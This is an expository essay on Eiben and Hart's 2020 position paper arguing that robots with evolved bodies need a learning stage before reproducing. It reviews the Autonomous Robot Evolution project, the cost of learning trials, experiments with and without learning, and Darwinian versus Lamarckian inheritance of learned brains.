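# Eiben and Hart's "If It Evolves It Needs to Learn" (2020): why robots with evolved bodies may need to learn after birth

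## What the paper argues and the project it came from

*If it evolves it needs to learn* (2020), by Gusz Eiben of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and Emma Hart of Edinburgh Napier University, is a two-page position paper in evolutionary robotics, a field in which researchers breed robot designs instead of drawing them up by hand. It appeared in the companion volume of GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation. Eiben and Hart argue that a robot with an evolved body should spend a period learning before it may have offspring, because it starts out with a body unlike its parents' and with control software that may not suit that body. They present an argument, a life cycle for robots and a set of definitions, but no experiment. They wrote the paper with a particular project in mind, which aimed to make robots evolve in the physical world.

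### Breeding a robot

Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), describe the field as applying the principles of natural evolution (selection, variation and heredity) to the design of robots. The heritable material is the genome, a piece of code that describes a robot. Nitschke and Eiben liken it to a specification sheet, with the finished robot as its physical expression. In the systems relevant to Eiben and Hart's paper, the genome has two parts. One describes the body, or morphology, meaning the robot's parts, joints and sensors and how they fit together. The other describes the brain, or controller, the software that turns sensor readings or internal rhythms into motor commands.

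Variation arises at reproduction, when an algorithm combines code from the genomes of two robots into a new genome and mutates it by changing a few items at random. The two robots themselves don't change. Selection gives the robots that do better on some measure more chances to reproduce, and the cycle repeats. "Parent", "child" and "birth" are shorthand for these operations on code and for the building of the new robot that follows. Hale, Buchanan and colleagues (2019), in *The ARE Robot Fabricator*, describe a small case with a population of 20 robots, 200 generations, a mutation rate of 0.2, and distance travelled as the measure of success. The genome in that case listed the position and orientation of every component.

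That run took place in simulation, as most do, because a simulated robot costs almost nothing to build. But a simulator only approximates the world, as Alan Winfield explains on Robohub in *Autonomous robot evolution* (2018), and robots that work well in it often work badly once built. Roboticists call this the reality gap. Evolution makes it worse because it favours anything that raises the score, including exploiting the simulator's mistakes. A bug allowed one of the robots that Hale and colleagues evolved to reach a high score with components that overlapped in space.

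A common compromise is to evolve robots in simulation and build only the winners, as Lipson and Pollack did in their Golem project of 2000. Hale and colleagues object that evolution then stops once the robots are built, so the behaviour of the real robots never influences selection. Eiben and Hart agree, and want bodies and brains to evolve together in hardware, which they think 3D printing has made viable. There were already some precedents. Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida used a robot arm to glue cubes into 100 simple robots per evolutionary run, though the robots had no sensors and only one type of motor. In *Real World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (2017), Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues took two physical robots through one complete life cycle and obtained one child, keeping every step as simple as possible.

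### The Autonomous Robot Evolution project

Eiben and Hart wrote their paper as part of Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE), a project of four universities. The University of York's *Autonomous Robot Evolution* page lists the partners as York, the University of the West of England, Edinburgh Napier and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the project, which ran from August 2018 to December 2022 according to Edinburgh Napier University's *Autonomous Robot Evolution* record. Rijcken, who interviewed Eiben, puts the consortium's grant at two million euros.

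The project mainly aimed to create a facility where robots would reproduce and a colony would evolve, in real time, to perform tasks that users set. The long-term hope was for robots that could work in places nobody can specify beforehand, such as asteroids or other planets, but Winfield wrote at the start that the robots would face a mock nuclear plant in the demonstration.

ARE planned to evolve robots in hardware and in simulation at the same time, because hardware alone is slow and expensive and simulation alone runs into the reality gap. Both processes would use the same genetic code, so a physical robot could mate with a simulated one, and their child could be printed, simulated or both. A program called the Ecosystem Manager would coordinate the two processes. Hale and colleagues expected hundreds of simulated generations to pass during the evaluation of a single physical robot. Physical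 robots would therefore be a tiny minority, so the team intended to give their results more weight.

The physical half depends on the Robot Fabricator. A 3D printer makes a plastic skeleton in the shape specified by the genome. A robot arm then takes ready-made "organs" from a rack, fixes them to the skeleton and connects them with cables. The organs are parts that a printer cannot yet make. One contains the control electronics and the battery, and others are wheels, joints or sensors. Printing takes several hours and assembly much less, so the design uses one arm for several printers. In the 2019 demonstration, people still carried the skeleton from the printer to the assembly area and attached the wheels by hand.

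Some genomes describe robots that this machinery can't build, so Hale and colleagues test each one for viability before printing. A design fails if, for instance, its skeleton is too big for the printer, it needs more organs than the rack holds, or printed plastic blocks the arm's path to an attachment point. The test covers only whether the body can be built, so a design can pass even if its brain can't drive that body.

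All reproduction goes through the one fabricator so that people can stop evolution by switching that machine off. Hale and colleagues reject robots that could copy themselves or lay the equivalent of eggs, for ethical and safety reasons.

Eiben and Hart's abstract refers to "(future)" systems. A year later, in *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben knew of two working robot fabricators, in Cambridge and Bristol, but no working facility for training the newborn robots. The learning stage that the 2020 paper calls indispensable was therefore still only planned in hardware.

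### From conception to conception

The paper's life cycle comes from *The Triangle of Life* (Eiben, Bredeche and colleagues, 2013). The corners of the triangle are conception, when a new genome becomes active and construction starts; delivery, when the robot is complete; and fertility, when it becomes able to have offspring. The sides are the stages between these moments: morphogenesis (the building of the body), infancy and mature life. The cycle runs from conception to conception, not from birth to death, because a robot may live on and have more offspring after its first.

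Eiben and colleagues gave infancy two purposes. The new robot learns to control its own body, "not unlike a newborn calf", and it has to prove itself before it uses resources on offspring. They left open what should count as growing up. The criterion could be the robot's age, its speed, the energy it has collected, or how seldom it bumps into things.

An EvoSphere is a physical habitat based on this triangle, with a place for each stage. Eiben and Hart describe how a robot passes through it:

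1. The Robot Fabricator builds the body and installs the brain that the genome specifies.
2. The robot enters the Training Facility. A learning algorithm starts from the inherited brain and tries out changed versions in the robot's own body, on basic skills such as walking or handling objects and then on more complex tasks. Each test of one candidate brain is a learning trial.
3. Learning stops when the robot reaches a required level of performance or when it has used up its learning budget, the number of trials it is allowed.
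4. A robot that has reached the level passes the maturity test. It counts as a fertile adult and goes into the Arena, where it works and may reproduce. A robot that has not reached it leaves the system for recycling.

Eiben and Hart allow some of the learning to happen in simulation, but they insist that learning or validation on the real robot must always follow, because training only in simulation would reintroduce the reality gap. Hale and colleagues planned to recycle the robots by reusing their organs in later ones and perhaps melting down their skeletons for new printing material.

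### Two loops and their vocabulary

This system adapts through two loops. The outer loop is evolution, which produces new robots with new bodies and new brains. The inner loop is learning, which produces new brains for one existing body. Eiben and Hart allow any learning method in the inner loop, including an evolutionary algorithm. In that case, each newborn robot has its own population of candidate brains that undergo mutation and selection, while the robots themselves undergo mutation and selection in the outer loop. "Individual" could then mean a robot or a candidate brain, and "fitness" could refer to either, so the paper defines five terms to prevent confusion.

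| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Inherited body | The body at birth, which comes from recombining the parents' genomes. It stays the same for life. |
| Inherited brain | The brain at birth, which also comes from recombination. Learning starts from it. |
| Learned brain | The brain at the end of infant learning. The maturity test judges the behaviour it produces. |
| Task performance | How well a robot does a task. It compares different brains in one body and drives learning. |
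| Fitness | The quantity that sets a robot's chance of reproducing. It compares different robots and drives evolution. |

The paper contains no formulas, but some notation helps distinguish the last two rows. P(b, c) is the task performance of brain c in body b. Learning keeps the body fixed and compares P(b, c₁) with P(b, c₂), P(b, c₃) and so on. Selection compares whole robots, F(b₁, c₁*) against F(b₂, c₂*), where F is fitness and the star marks a learned brain. A robot can have the best of a hundred candidate brains for its body and still rarely reproduce because the body is poor.

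Designers may build task performance into fitness, so that the evolutionary and learning loops use the same measurement but still make different comparisons. Later literature does not always separate task performance from fitness sharply either. In *Real-World Robot Evolution*, the test at the end of infancy also determines the robot's fitness, whereas in the 2020 paper a robot must first pass a test of task performance, and fitness is used later, in the Arena.

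These definitions don't specify whether the inherited brain or the learned one goes into the next generation's genome. Eiben and Hart leave that choice to the designer, unless the genome holds only a rule for generating the brain and learning changes the brain that the rule produced. In that case, the learned brain cannot be passed on. With either choice, a robot's fitness depends on how it behaves with its learned brain.

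### The argument

Laid out as premises, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Reproduction is random. Recombination and mutation shuffle the parents' genomes without checking whether the pieces belong together.
2. A child's body therefore differs from the bodies of its parents.
3. The child's brain comes out of the same shuffling, so it may fit the new body badly, even if both parents had brains that suited them.
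4. Learning during infancy reduces the misfit, and the maturity test stops robots that still perform poorly from breeding, which saves resources.
5. So, wherever bodies evolve, evolution must include learning during the robot's lifetime.

The misfit in the third premise is now usually called body-brain mismatch, and it has become a standard starting point in work from Eiben's group. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (Luo, Eiben and colleagues, 2021) and *Comparing lifetime learning methods for morphologically evolving robots* (2022) both repeat the premise almost unchanged.

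The first premise is true by design. The second is slightly overstated in the abstract, where the child's body is "inevitably" different. A mutation can leave the body unchanged, and two similar parents can have a child just like them, but this matters little to the argument. The third premise is only that the brain *may* fit the body badly. How often this happens, and how bad the fit is, are empirical questions that could not be settled in two pages without an experiment.

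Eiben later added a second reason for learning. Many brains are possible for any given body, and reproduction produces only one of them. That one is very unlikely to be the best, so Eiben expects a search among the others to find a better one, even when the inherited brain fits the body fairly well. This reason seems stronger than the first because it doesn't depend on how badly reproduction mismatches body and brain.

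The fourth premise combines two separable claims. A maturity test would keep poor robots from breeding even if they learned nothing beforehand. Without learning, however, the test would also reject good bodies that happened to come with the wrong brain. Learning before the test gives the brain a chance to adapt to the body.

### An invented family

Eiben and Hart write that in the worst case the mismatch between body and brain is complete, for example because the robot has more sensors than its controller has inputs, and in the best case the brain's parameters only need some tuning. The following invented example, with invented numbers, illustrates both cases.

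Suppose parent A has four leg joints and two distance sensors. Its brain is a small neural network with two inputs, one per sensor, and four outputs, one per joint. Parent B has six joints, three sensors and longer legs, so its network has three inputs and six outputs. Both walk well, and they have two children.

The first child gets A's four joints and two sensors, B's long legs, and A's brain. The brain's two inputs match the two sensors, and its four outputs match the four joints. But it swings the legs at a rhythm that suited short ones, so the robot lurches. This is the best case, because the brain has the right structure and learning just has to find better values for its existing parameters.

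The second child gets A's joints and brain but B's three sensors, so its third sensor has nowhere to send its readings. If it had also inherited B's six joints, two of them would never receive a command. Eiben describes this kind of mismatch in his 2021 paper. Adjusting the network's existing parameters cannot fix it. Either the learning method must be able to add inputs and outputs to the network, or the system must connect the spare parts in some default way before learning starts. Eiben and Hart do not say which they have in mind. They allow any learning method, which covers algorithms that change a network's structure, but an algorithm that only tunes parameters would not fix the worst case.

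Suppose the maturity test requires a robot to walk one metre in a minute, with a budget of 100 learning trials. The first child covers 30 centimetres with its inherited brain. By trial 40 its best brain covers 70, and at trial 73 one reaches 104. Learning stops, the robot passes, and it enters the Arena, where its fitness will depend on what the designers chose to reward. The second child starts at 10 centimetres, with its third sensor still unconnected, and has reached only 60 after 100 trials, so it is recycled and its organs go back on the rack.

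The test result doesn't show why the second child failed. Its body may have been hopeless, the learning method may have been wrong for it, or another 50 trials might have been enough. The child fails the maturity test in all three cases, so such a system will favour bodies that learn quickly under the method and budget in use, which may not be the ones that would be best in the end.

### From "mitigates" to "must"

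Eiben and Hart state their thesis more strongly than they argue for it. They write in both the abstract and the final sentence that evolving robot systems "must" include learning, but the text in between supports weaker claims, that an infancy stage "mitigates" the mismatch and that the life cycle "should" include one. The thesis also becomes broader, since the abstract is about real robots that evolve in the real world, while the final sentence covers any system in which bodies evolve, which, read literally, includes simulations.

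Eiben narrowed the claim again a year later. He wrote that a learning stage is "neat-to-have" in simulation and a "need-to-have" only for physical evolution, because building another body takes so much longer than trying another brain. This thesis is more careful, and it depends on a practical premise about this difference in time, which the 2020 paper hardly mentions.

Even in the narrower form, the conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated. If learning reduces the mismatch between body and brain, it is worth considering. But to show that evolution needs learning, one would also have to show that trials spent on learning achieve more than the same effort spent on further evolution, and that no other remedy would work as well. Eiben and Hart mention other remedies very briefly. They expect indirect encodings, in which the genome holds a rule for generating the brain instead of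 a list of its parts, to reduce the mismatch. They also consider a completely general brain that works in every possible body, but set it aside in one sentence as "very challenging" to evolve.

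## Does learning after birth repay its cost?

Eiben's claim that physical evolution needs learning rests on a short calculation in *Real-World Robot Evolution*, which Luo, Stuurman and colleagues repeat in *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*. The calculation assumes that building a robot takes 12 hours, installing a brain takes 10 seconds and testing it takes one minute. Building a thousand new robots and testing each once then takes about 501 days, while a thousand learning trials in an existing body take less than a day.

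### The price of a learning trial

Nobody has to choose between a thousand robots and a thousand trials in one robot, so this comparison makes learning look cheaper than it is. What matters is how much more each robot costs if it has to learn. If B is the time to build a robot, t the time to install and test one brain, and N the learning budget, the cost per robot is

C = B + N × t

With B at 720 minutes and t at 70 seconds, a robot takes 721 minutes if it gets a single test and 837 minutes, or 16% more, if it gets 100 trials. A thousand untrained robots would take 501 days, enough time to build and train 862. Learning is therefore worthwhile if 862 trained robots contribute more to evolution than 1,000 untrained ones, a condition that seems easy to meet.

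In simulation, B is close to zero, so giving each robot a hundred trials instead of one takes about a hundred times as much computing time. The same computing time is enough to train ten robots or to test a thousand once each.

| Trials per robot | Physical robot (12-hour build) | Simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 721 minutes | 1 trial |
| 100 | 837 minutes (16% more) | 100 times as much |
| 300 | 1,070 minutes (48% more) | 300 times as much |
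| 1,000 | 1,887 minutes (162% more) | 1,000 times as much |

On these figures, 617 trials take as long as building another body. The result depends on robots being slow to build, and Eiben assumes a single production facility. If several printers worked in parallel while the robots still queued for one training area, the build time per robot would fall and learning would take more time relative to building.

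Researchers compare evolution with and without learning in two ways. Some count robots or generations, which reflects physical evolution, where building bodies takes the most resources. Others count tests, usually called function evaluations, which is fairer in simulation. In the same experiment, learning can look better by one count and worse by the other.

### Thirty generations with and without learning

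Luo and colleagues evolved simulated robots of up to ten modules: a core with the electronics, plain bricks and motorised hinges. Each robot had 50 simulated seconds to travel towards a target in each of three directions. In one version of the experiment, fitness depended on how well the robot did with its inherited brain, while in the other the robot first had 100 learning trials. Both versions ran for 30 generations, with 50 new robots per generation, and the team repeated the experiment ten times.

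The brains were rhythm generators, which roboticists call central pattern generators after the nerve circuits behind rhythmic movements such as walking and swimming in animals. Each hinge has a pair of artificial neurons, x and y, that drive each other:

dx/dt = w·y and dy/dt = −w·x

The two neurons' values rise and fall in a steady wave whose speed depends on w, and a third neuron turns x into a command for the motor. Connections between nearby hinges let their waves influence each other, so the hinges can move together in a gait. Learning changes only the strengths of these connections. The wiring follows from the body, because the genome holds a rule that gives a strength for any pair of hinge positions. Since every hinge in a newborn robot was certain to have a controller, the experiment tested only the milder mismatch between body and brain, in which the brain just needs tuning.

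The fitness formula rewards steering as well as speed. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

F = (|β| / L) × (β / (θ + 1) − 0.01α)

where β is the distance covered in the target's direction, L the length of the path, θ the angle by which the robot missed and α its distance from the target line. A robot that walks straight towards the target scores β. A fast robot that wanders scores much less.

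Robots that learned reached high fitness in far fewer generations. The first generation of 100 random robots, once trained, already had higher fitness than the untrained population reached after 30 generations. Those 100 robots had not evolved, so their advantage came entirely from learning. The lead in speed was smaller according to the paper's conclusion, with eight generations of learning robots matching 21 generations without learning. If each robot took 12 hours to build, building and testing the trained first generation would take 74 days, compared with 779 days for the 1,550 untrained robots. In simulation, where nothing has to be built, the trained robots need more computation because they require 30,000 tests rather than 4,650.

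Luo and colleagues also continued evolution without learning until both versions had used 150,000 tests. By then, evolution without learning had produced 50,000 robots over 999 generations, while the version with learning had produced 500 over nine. The best robots with learning were far fitter than the best without it, but mean fitness was slightly higher in the population without learning. The learning population's lower mean may only reflect its fewer generations, since nine rounds of selection leave many more poor robots in the population than 999 do. For someone who wants one good robot, the maximum matters more than the mean.

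In a single run, evolution alone reached a best fitness of 1.92 after 30,000 evaluations, and Luo and colleagues write that the learning version needed "less than 249" to get there. That limit is too low by a factor of a hundred, because they multiply 83 robots (the best was number 83) by three directions but leave out the 100 trials that each robot received. The correct limit is 24,900. An earlier robot may already have passed 1.92, but the demonstrated reduction in evaluations shrinks from more than 99% to about 17%. Robot 83's own fitness of 31.90 is better evidence for learning, since it is almost 17 times the best that evolution alone achieved with slightly more evaluations.

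### Bodies that suit learning

Learning changes only the robots' brains, but it also led to different bodies. Evolution alone converged on flat robots made of hinges, without bricks. With learning, the best robots had more bricks and limbs, were highly symmetrical and varied more. This is probably because bodies are then selected by how well they perform with a trained brain.

Which bodies benefit seems to depend on the setup. Miras, De Carlo and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving-Controllers Versus Learning-Controllers for Morphologically Evolvable Robots*, had run a similar experiment with robots of up to 100 modules and speed in any direction as the goal. They tested whether learning would help robots with many limbs, which are harder to coordinate, and found that it did not. Both versions of the experiment converged on large robots with few, long limbs, though the robots in the learning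 version were bigger.

Miras and colleagues also estimated how much time learning would save with physical robots, assuming four hours to build each robot and 30 seconds per trial. Their learning robots took nine generations to reach the average speed that evolution alone reached in 30. Building and testing would take 159,500 minutes for 550 trained robots and 372,775 minutes for 1,550 untrained ones. The paper gives the second number as 327,775, apparently with two digits swapped, so the saving should be 148 days rather than the 116 it reports.

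Both teams tracked the learning delta, which is a robot's performance after learning minus its performance before. It grew over the generations in both experiments and in Luo, Zeeuwe and Eiben's *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021). Luo and colleagues conclude that evolution produces better and better learners. The learning delta alone is weak support for this, because a robot with a faster body can have a larger delta without learning any better. If one robot improves from 1 to 3 centimetres per second and its descendant improves from 2 to 6, the delta doubles, but both robots have tripled their speed.

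In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) measured the speed of learning directly. They evolved about 4,000 simulated bodies over some ten generations and trained a neural network from scratch in each one, using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Later bodies needed fewer training steps to reach a fixed level of performance. Since no network inherited anything, the improvement must have come from the bodies. Gupta and colleagues call this a morphological Baldwin effect, after Baldwin's conjecture that behaviour early generations must learn can gradually become instinctive in later ones, without offspring inheriting what their parents learned.

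They then gave the best bodies eight new tasks, again with untrained brains. Bodies evolved to push a box over rough terrain did better on seven of them than bodies evolved on flat ground, and the difference grew when each body had only a fifth of the training. Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, found something similar using a simulator that lets the learning algorithm calculate which way to change the brain. Evolution reliably produced bodies for which that calculation led more smoothly to good behaviour.

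Gupta and colleagues compared earlier and later bodies, all of them trained, so their results are better evidence that evolution can make learning less demanding than that learning was worthwhile in the first place. The results also come only from simulation, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

### Choosing a learner

The number of trials a robot needs also depends on the learning algorithm, which has to work in bodies nobody has seen before. In *Comparing lifetime learning methods for morphologically evolving robots*, van Diggelen, Ferrante and Eiben tested three algorithms on 20 simulated bodies, chosen to be as different as possible. Each algorithm had 300 trials to teach a body to walk, and the team repeated this 30 times per body.

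The first was Bayesian optimisation. It uses all trials so far to build a statistical model of how performance depends on the brain's settings. The model predicts the performance of any untested setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm next tries the setting with the highest combination of predicted performance and uncertainty, so it explores uncertain settings as well as promising ones. The other two, NIPES and RevDE, are evolutionary algorithms that breed candidate brains. NIPES also rewards novelty and restarts with a larger population when it stops improving, while RevDE makes new candidates from the differences between existing ones.

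| | Bayesian optimisation | NIPES | RevDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best speed (cm/s) | 4.11 | 4.40 | 4.12 |
| Average trials to the best result | 149 | 171 | 151 |
| Variance of that number across bodies | 96 | 456 | 173 |

The differences in speed were not statistically significant, but NIPES needed significantly more trials, and that number varied much more from body to body. Its results also depended more on chance. For a physical robot, 22 extra trials add less than half an hour to a 12-hour build, so the variation between bodies seems the more serious problem, because it can bias evolution towards bodies that suit the algorithm. Van Diggelen and colleagues saw hints that NIPES favours bodies with many joints.

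They suggest that 200 trials might be enough for decent performance, at least for walking on a flat floor. Luo and colleagues chose a version of RevDE for their experiment because Bayesian optimisation, though it needs few trials, takes a lot of computing time between them.

### When evolution catches up

A simulation study from the University of Oslo found less benefit. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2024, *More complex environments may be required to discover benefits of lifetime learning*) evolved robots to travel in one direction, either on flat ground or over a 35-centimetre hill every two metres. Each robot had either a single trial, with no learning, or 30 or 50 trials in which to learn. The group ran each setup five times. For the same number of robots built, learning helped in both environments. But after 100,000 evaluations, average fitness on flat ground was nearly the same for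 all three trial budgets. On the hills, robots with 30 or 50 trials did significantly better than those with one.

The comparison group in this study was weak. Only the bodies evolved, and each robot in that group got a random brain and a single trial. De Bruin and colleagues acknowledge that evolving the brains could make the group perform much better. The result on flat ground is more convincing for this, since learning failed to beat even random brains there, but some of learning's lead on the hills may have come from the weakness of the comparison group, which makes that result less convincing.

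The Oslo result is compatible with the large advantage for learning that Luo and colleagues found, also on flat ground. That advantage was in the best robots, on a task that required steering. The Oslo group compared averages, and the average in Luo and colleagues' experiment did not favour learning either when the number of evaluations was equal.

In its next study, *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026), the Oslo group evolved the robots' brains as well as their bodies. The robots had to cross rough ground, either without learning or after 30 trials of Bayesian optimisation that started from their inherited settings. The group also compared two ways of choosing which robots survived. Elitist selection kept the best 200 from the parents and offspring combined. Generational replacement replaced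 all the parents with their offspring, which kept the bodies more varied.

After 166 generations, the best robots with learning had an average score of 12.77 under elitist selection, compared with 8.81 without learning. Under generational replacement, the averages were 11.81 with learning and 8.75 without. Both differences were highly significant, but neither was significant when the runs with and without learning were compared at the same number of evaluations. Evolution alone had caught up after about 500,000 evaluations, or 2,500 generations.

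De Bruin and colleagues then asked how much of the gap at generation 166 came from untuned brains. They took the final 200 bodies of each run without learning and gave each one 500 trials to learn. Under elitist selection, the best score rose from 8.81 to 11.10, which closed more than half of the gap. Under generational replacement, it rose only from 8.75 to 9.67. These robots still did not quite match those that had learned during evolution, which had received 30 trials per body. Learning during evolution therefore probably led to better bodies too.

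The group suggests that a learning phase after evolution might make learning during evolution unnecessary. This is attractive in simulation, where evolving first and learning afterwards takes about 133,000 evaluations instead of nearly a million. It makes little sense when each robot takes 12 hours to build, because both approaches need some 33,000 robots. Postponing learning would then save only about 4% of the time and lose 13% of the performance under elitist selection.

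### Trials on physical robots

There is little evidence from hardware. In the 2017 proof of concept, *Real World Evolution of Robot Morphologies*, printing and assembling each robot took about a day, and 30 learning trials took 20 to 30 minutes, so learning added about 2% to the time per robot. The robots started with random brains and could cross the arena after those trials. But they performed much worse than in simulation, and an average of 1.5 motors broke per run. The cost formula leaves out such repairs, which could easily take longer than the trials. The project produced only one child robot, so it could not show whether learning speeds up evolution.

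Physical robots have also evolved without infant learning. The glued-cube robots of Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida improved over ten generations, but their bodies had only a handful of cubes, so there were few ways for a brain to control them badly.

The ARE team later built four generations of physical robots. Before each generation, evolution and learning in simulation produced 500 designs, and the team chose five to build. Each physical robot ran its simulated brain ten times, tried 80 random variations of it and then repeated the best one ten times. All six robots in a sample improved. Their brains had already adapted to their bodies in simulation, so these trials corrected for the reality gap. This reason to learn in hardware would remain even if every child inherited a brain that matched its body. Robots seem to differ in how much correction they need, since Strgar and colleagues found that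 one of their evolved robots kept its simulated behaviour when built.

ARE's machines took about four hours on average to print a body, and the Robot Fabricator could make roughly ten robots a week. If a robot took four and a half hours to build and trials were as short as in Eiben's example, 100 trials would add roughly 40% to the time each robot takes, compared with 16% for a 12-hour build. All 20 robots went through the learning stage, so the experiment had no untrained population for comparison.

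Learning changed which robots looked best. With brains straight from simulation, legged robots generally did better than wheeled ones, because wheels got caught on the edges of the floor tiles. The wheeled robots gained the most from learning, so selecting robots after the trials, rather than before, would probably favour wheels over legs.

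## Should offspring inherit what their parents learned?

When a trained robot reproduces, the system can use either the brain the robot was born with or the one it learned. The first child in the invented family walked 30 centimetres with its inborn brain and 104 centimetres with the brain it had learned after 73 trials. A system that uses the inborn brain for reproduction is called Darwinian, and one that uses the learned brain is called Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that parents pass on traits they acquire during life.

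In both systems, fitness depends on the learned brain. A Darwinian population can therefore still evolve bodies that learn well, but offspring start without what their parents learned. Biologists have long dismissed Lamarck's idea as an account of nature, but in robots it only requires copying the learned values instead of the inherited ones. Eiben and Hart called the choice "an open question" in 2020, when there were few studies but the first results were encouraging.

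### Learning the rule instead of the brain

Eiben and Hart point out that Lamarckian inheritance is impossible if the genome holds only a rule for generating the brain and learning changes the brain itself. Suppose the rule gives a newborn 20 connection strengths, which learning then adjusts. To pass on the adjusted numbers, the system would need a new rule that produces exactly those numbers, and it has no procedure for finding one. The robots in the experiment by Luo, Stuurman and colleagues, where learning helped so much, had this kind of genome, so they could not have passed on what they learned.

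The problem disappears if learning changes the rule itself. In *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots*, Jelisavcic, Glette and colleagues (2019) gave each robot ten such rules, which were small networks that turn joint coordinates into connection strengths. Because every joint has coordinates, any rule can be applied to any body. During infancy, a learning algorithm bred better rules from these ten. A Lamarckian child started with the five best learned rules of each parent, while a Darwinian child started with rules its parents had been born with.

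The team evolved five random populations of 20 robots for ten generations, with speed as fitness. Lamarckian robots were clearly faster when they had 10 or 100 learning trials. With 1,000 trials the gap was smaller, and the Darwinian robots had caught up by the last generations. Inheriting learned brains therefore seems mainly to save trials. With Eiben's 70-second trials, cutting the number from 1,000 to 100 saves 1,050 minutes per robot, but cutting it from 100 to ten saves only another 105 minutes.

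### When the joints and sensors don't match

If the brain is an ordinary neural network, as in the invented family, a parent's learned network may have the wrong number of inputs or outputs for the child's body. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen list several ways to solve this problem in *Integrating Sample Inheritance into Bayesian Optimization for Evolutionary Robotics* (2025).

One approach is to transfer only what the parent's and child's bodies have in common. Harada and Iba did this with soft robots in *Lamarckian Co-design of Soft Robots via Transfer Learning* (2024), copying the network weights that parent and child share. Their robots did better than robots that learned without the transfer. Muff, Miras and Eiben (2026), in *Limits of Lamarckian Evolution Under Pressure of Morphological Novelty*, use a similar method for robots made of bricks and hinges. The weights for a hinge that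 the parent lacked start at zero. The child also inherits the learning algorithm's record of which weights were useful to change together when its parent learned.

Another way is to store values for every joint a robot could have, as Luo, Miras, Tomczak and Eiben did in *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (2023). Luo, Miras and colleagues explain how many values this takes in *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024). A robot of at most ten modules fits on a grid of 21 by 21 cells, which leaves 440 possible joint positions around the core at the centre. Each position needs 14 weights, one for the joint's own rhythm and 13 for its connections to possible neighbours. The genome is therefore a table of 6,160 weights, of which each robot uses only a few. After a robot learns, the system writes its improved weights back into the table.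 A child with a joint where its parent had none inherits weights that the parent carried but never used, so they may be useless or may date from an ancestor that did have a joint there.

The ARE team replaced inheritance from parents with a shared archive. In *Morpho-evolution with learning using a controller archive as an inheritance mechanism*, Le Goff, Buchanan and colleagues (2021) gave the archive one cell for each combination of sensors, wheels and joints. Each cell holds the best brain that any robot with that combination has learned so far. A newborn with two sensors and four wheels starts from the brain in the matching cell, or from a random brain if the cell is empty. If the robot learns a better brain, that brain replaces the stored one.

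The team compared evolution with and without the archive in simulation, with 25 bodies per generation, up to 200 trials per body and 20 repetitions. In one task, robots had 30 seconds to visit as many of 64 zones as they could in a room with obstacles. After 20 generations, the best robots visited 26 to 28 zones with the archive and 22 to 24 without it. The other task, run in two rooms called the arena and the escape room, was to find a beacon that stood in three different places in turn. In the arena, robots with the archive succeeded in every run, after about four generations. Without it they needed about six, and some runs never succeeded. In the escape room, the archive made no difference to the final result. Newborn robots started from a higher level with the archive in all three rooms.

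The learning delta stayed about the same over the generations, with or without the archive, so the robots gained from a better start rather than from learning more. It is a little surprising that the archive gave them a better start, because it ignores the shape of the skeleton and the position of the parts on it. Evolution may have made the task easy, since most of the successful robots had three to five wheels and no joints, and Le Goff and colleagues note that wheeled robots are easier to control. The comparison also does not test Darwinian inheritance in Eiben and Hart's sense, because robots without the archive started with random brains instead of inherited ones.

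In a later ARE study, *Evaluation of Frameworks That Combine Evolution and Learning to Design Robots*, Li, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested three scenarios that favoured different bodies and ways of moving. Learning improved performance only if offspring inherited the learned brain. That can't be true of every system, because learning helped greatly without such inheritance in the experiment by Luo, Stuurman and colleagues. But their robots came from a much simpler space of possible bodies, built from bricks and hinges, whereas ARE's robots have printed skeletons of almost any shape and mix wheels, joints and sensors.

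### How much the child must resemble its parent

A parent's brain may be of little use in a very different body, even if it can be transferred. Jelisavcic and colleagues had already found that the benefit of inheriting a brain shrank as children differed more from their parents, although the correlations were weak, between −0.2 and −0.3. For a few bodies, learning from scratch worked better.

The 2025 experiment by de Bruin and colleagues tested inheritance where trials are scarce. Each robot had only 30, and it learned by Bayesian optimisation. The robots had to move forward on flat, hilly, rugged or stepped ground, and the team ran every setup 20 times for 500 generations. It compared three kinds of start:

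- No learned information: the child inherited the settings its parent was born with, slightly mutated.
- The parent's results: the child received all 30 of its parent's trials as a first, uncertain estimate of what works, and then ran 30 of its own.
- The parent's best settings: the child spent its first five trials retesting its parent's five best brains in its own body and had 25 left for new ones.

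Without information learned by the parent, Bayesian optimisation did hardly better than trying 30 random brains and keeping the best. It beat random search when the team allowed more trials, so the original limit was probably too low. Retesting the parent's five best brains in the offspring worked best overall. Giving the offspring the parent's results without retesting them also helped in most cases, but less reliably, presumably because those results came from a different body.

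The benefit went almost entirely to children that closely resembled their parents. De Bruin and colleagues measured resemblance by the number of edits needed to turn one body plan into the other, and counted how many children outperformed their parents. Inheritance produced more such children than the setup without it at a distance of one edit, but fewer at two. This measure may understate the benefit of inheritance, because parents in those runs had better brains, so their children had to perform better to outperform them.

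Muff and colleagues studied the same question by changing what evolution rewards. They ran Lamarckian and Darwinian evolution 20 times each, with 1,000 trials per robot, and rewarded either distance alone or distance multiplied by how unusual the body was. With distance alone, Lamarckian evolution did significantly better (p = 0.039). With the added reward for unusual bodies, children resembled their parents less, and the Lamarckian advantage was no longer significant (p = 0.136).

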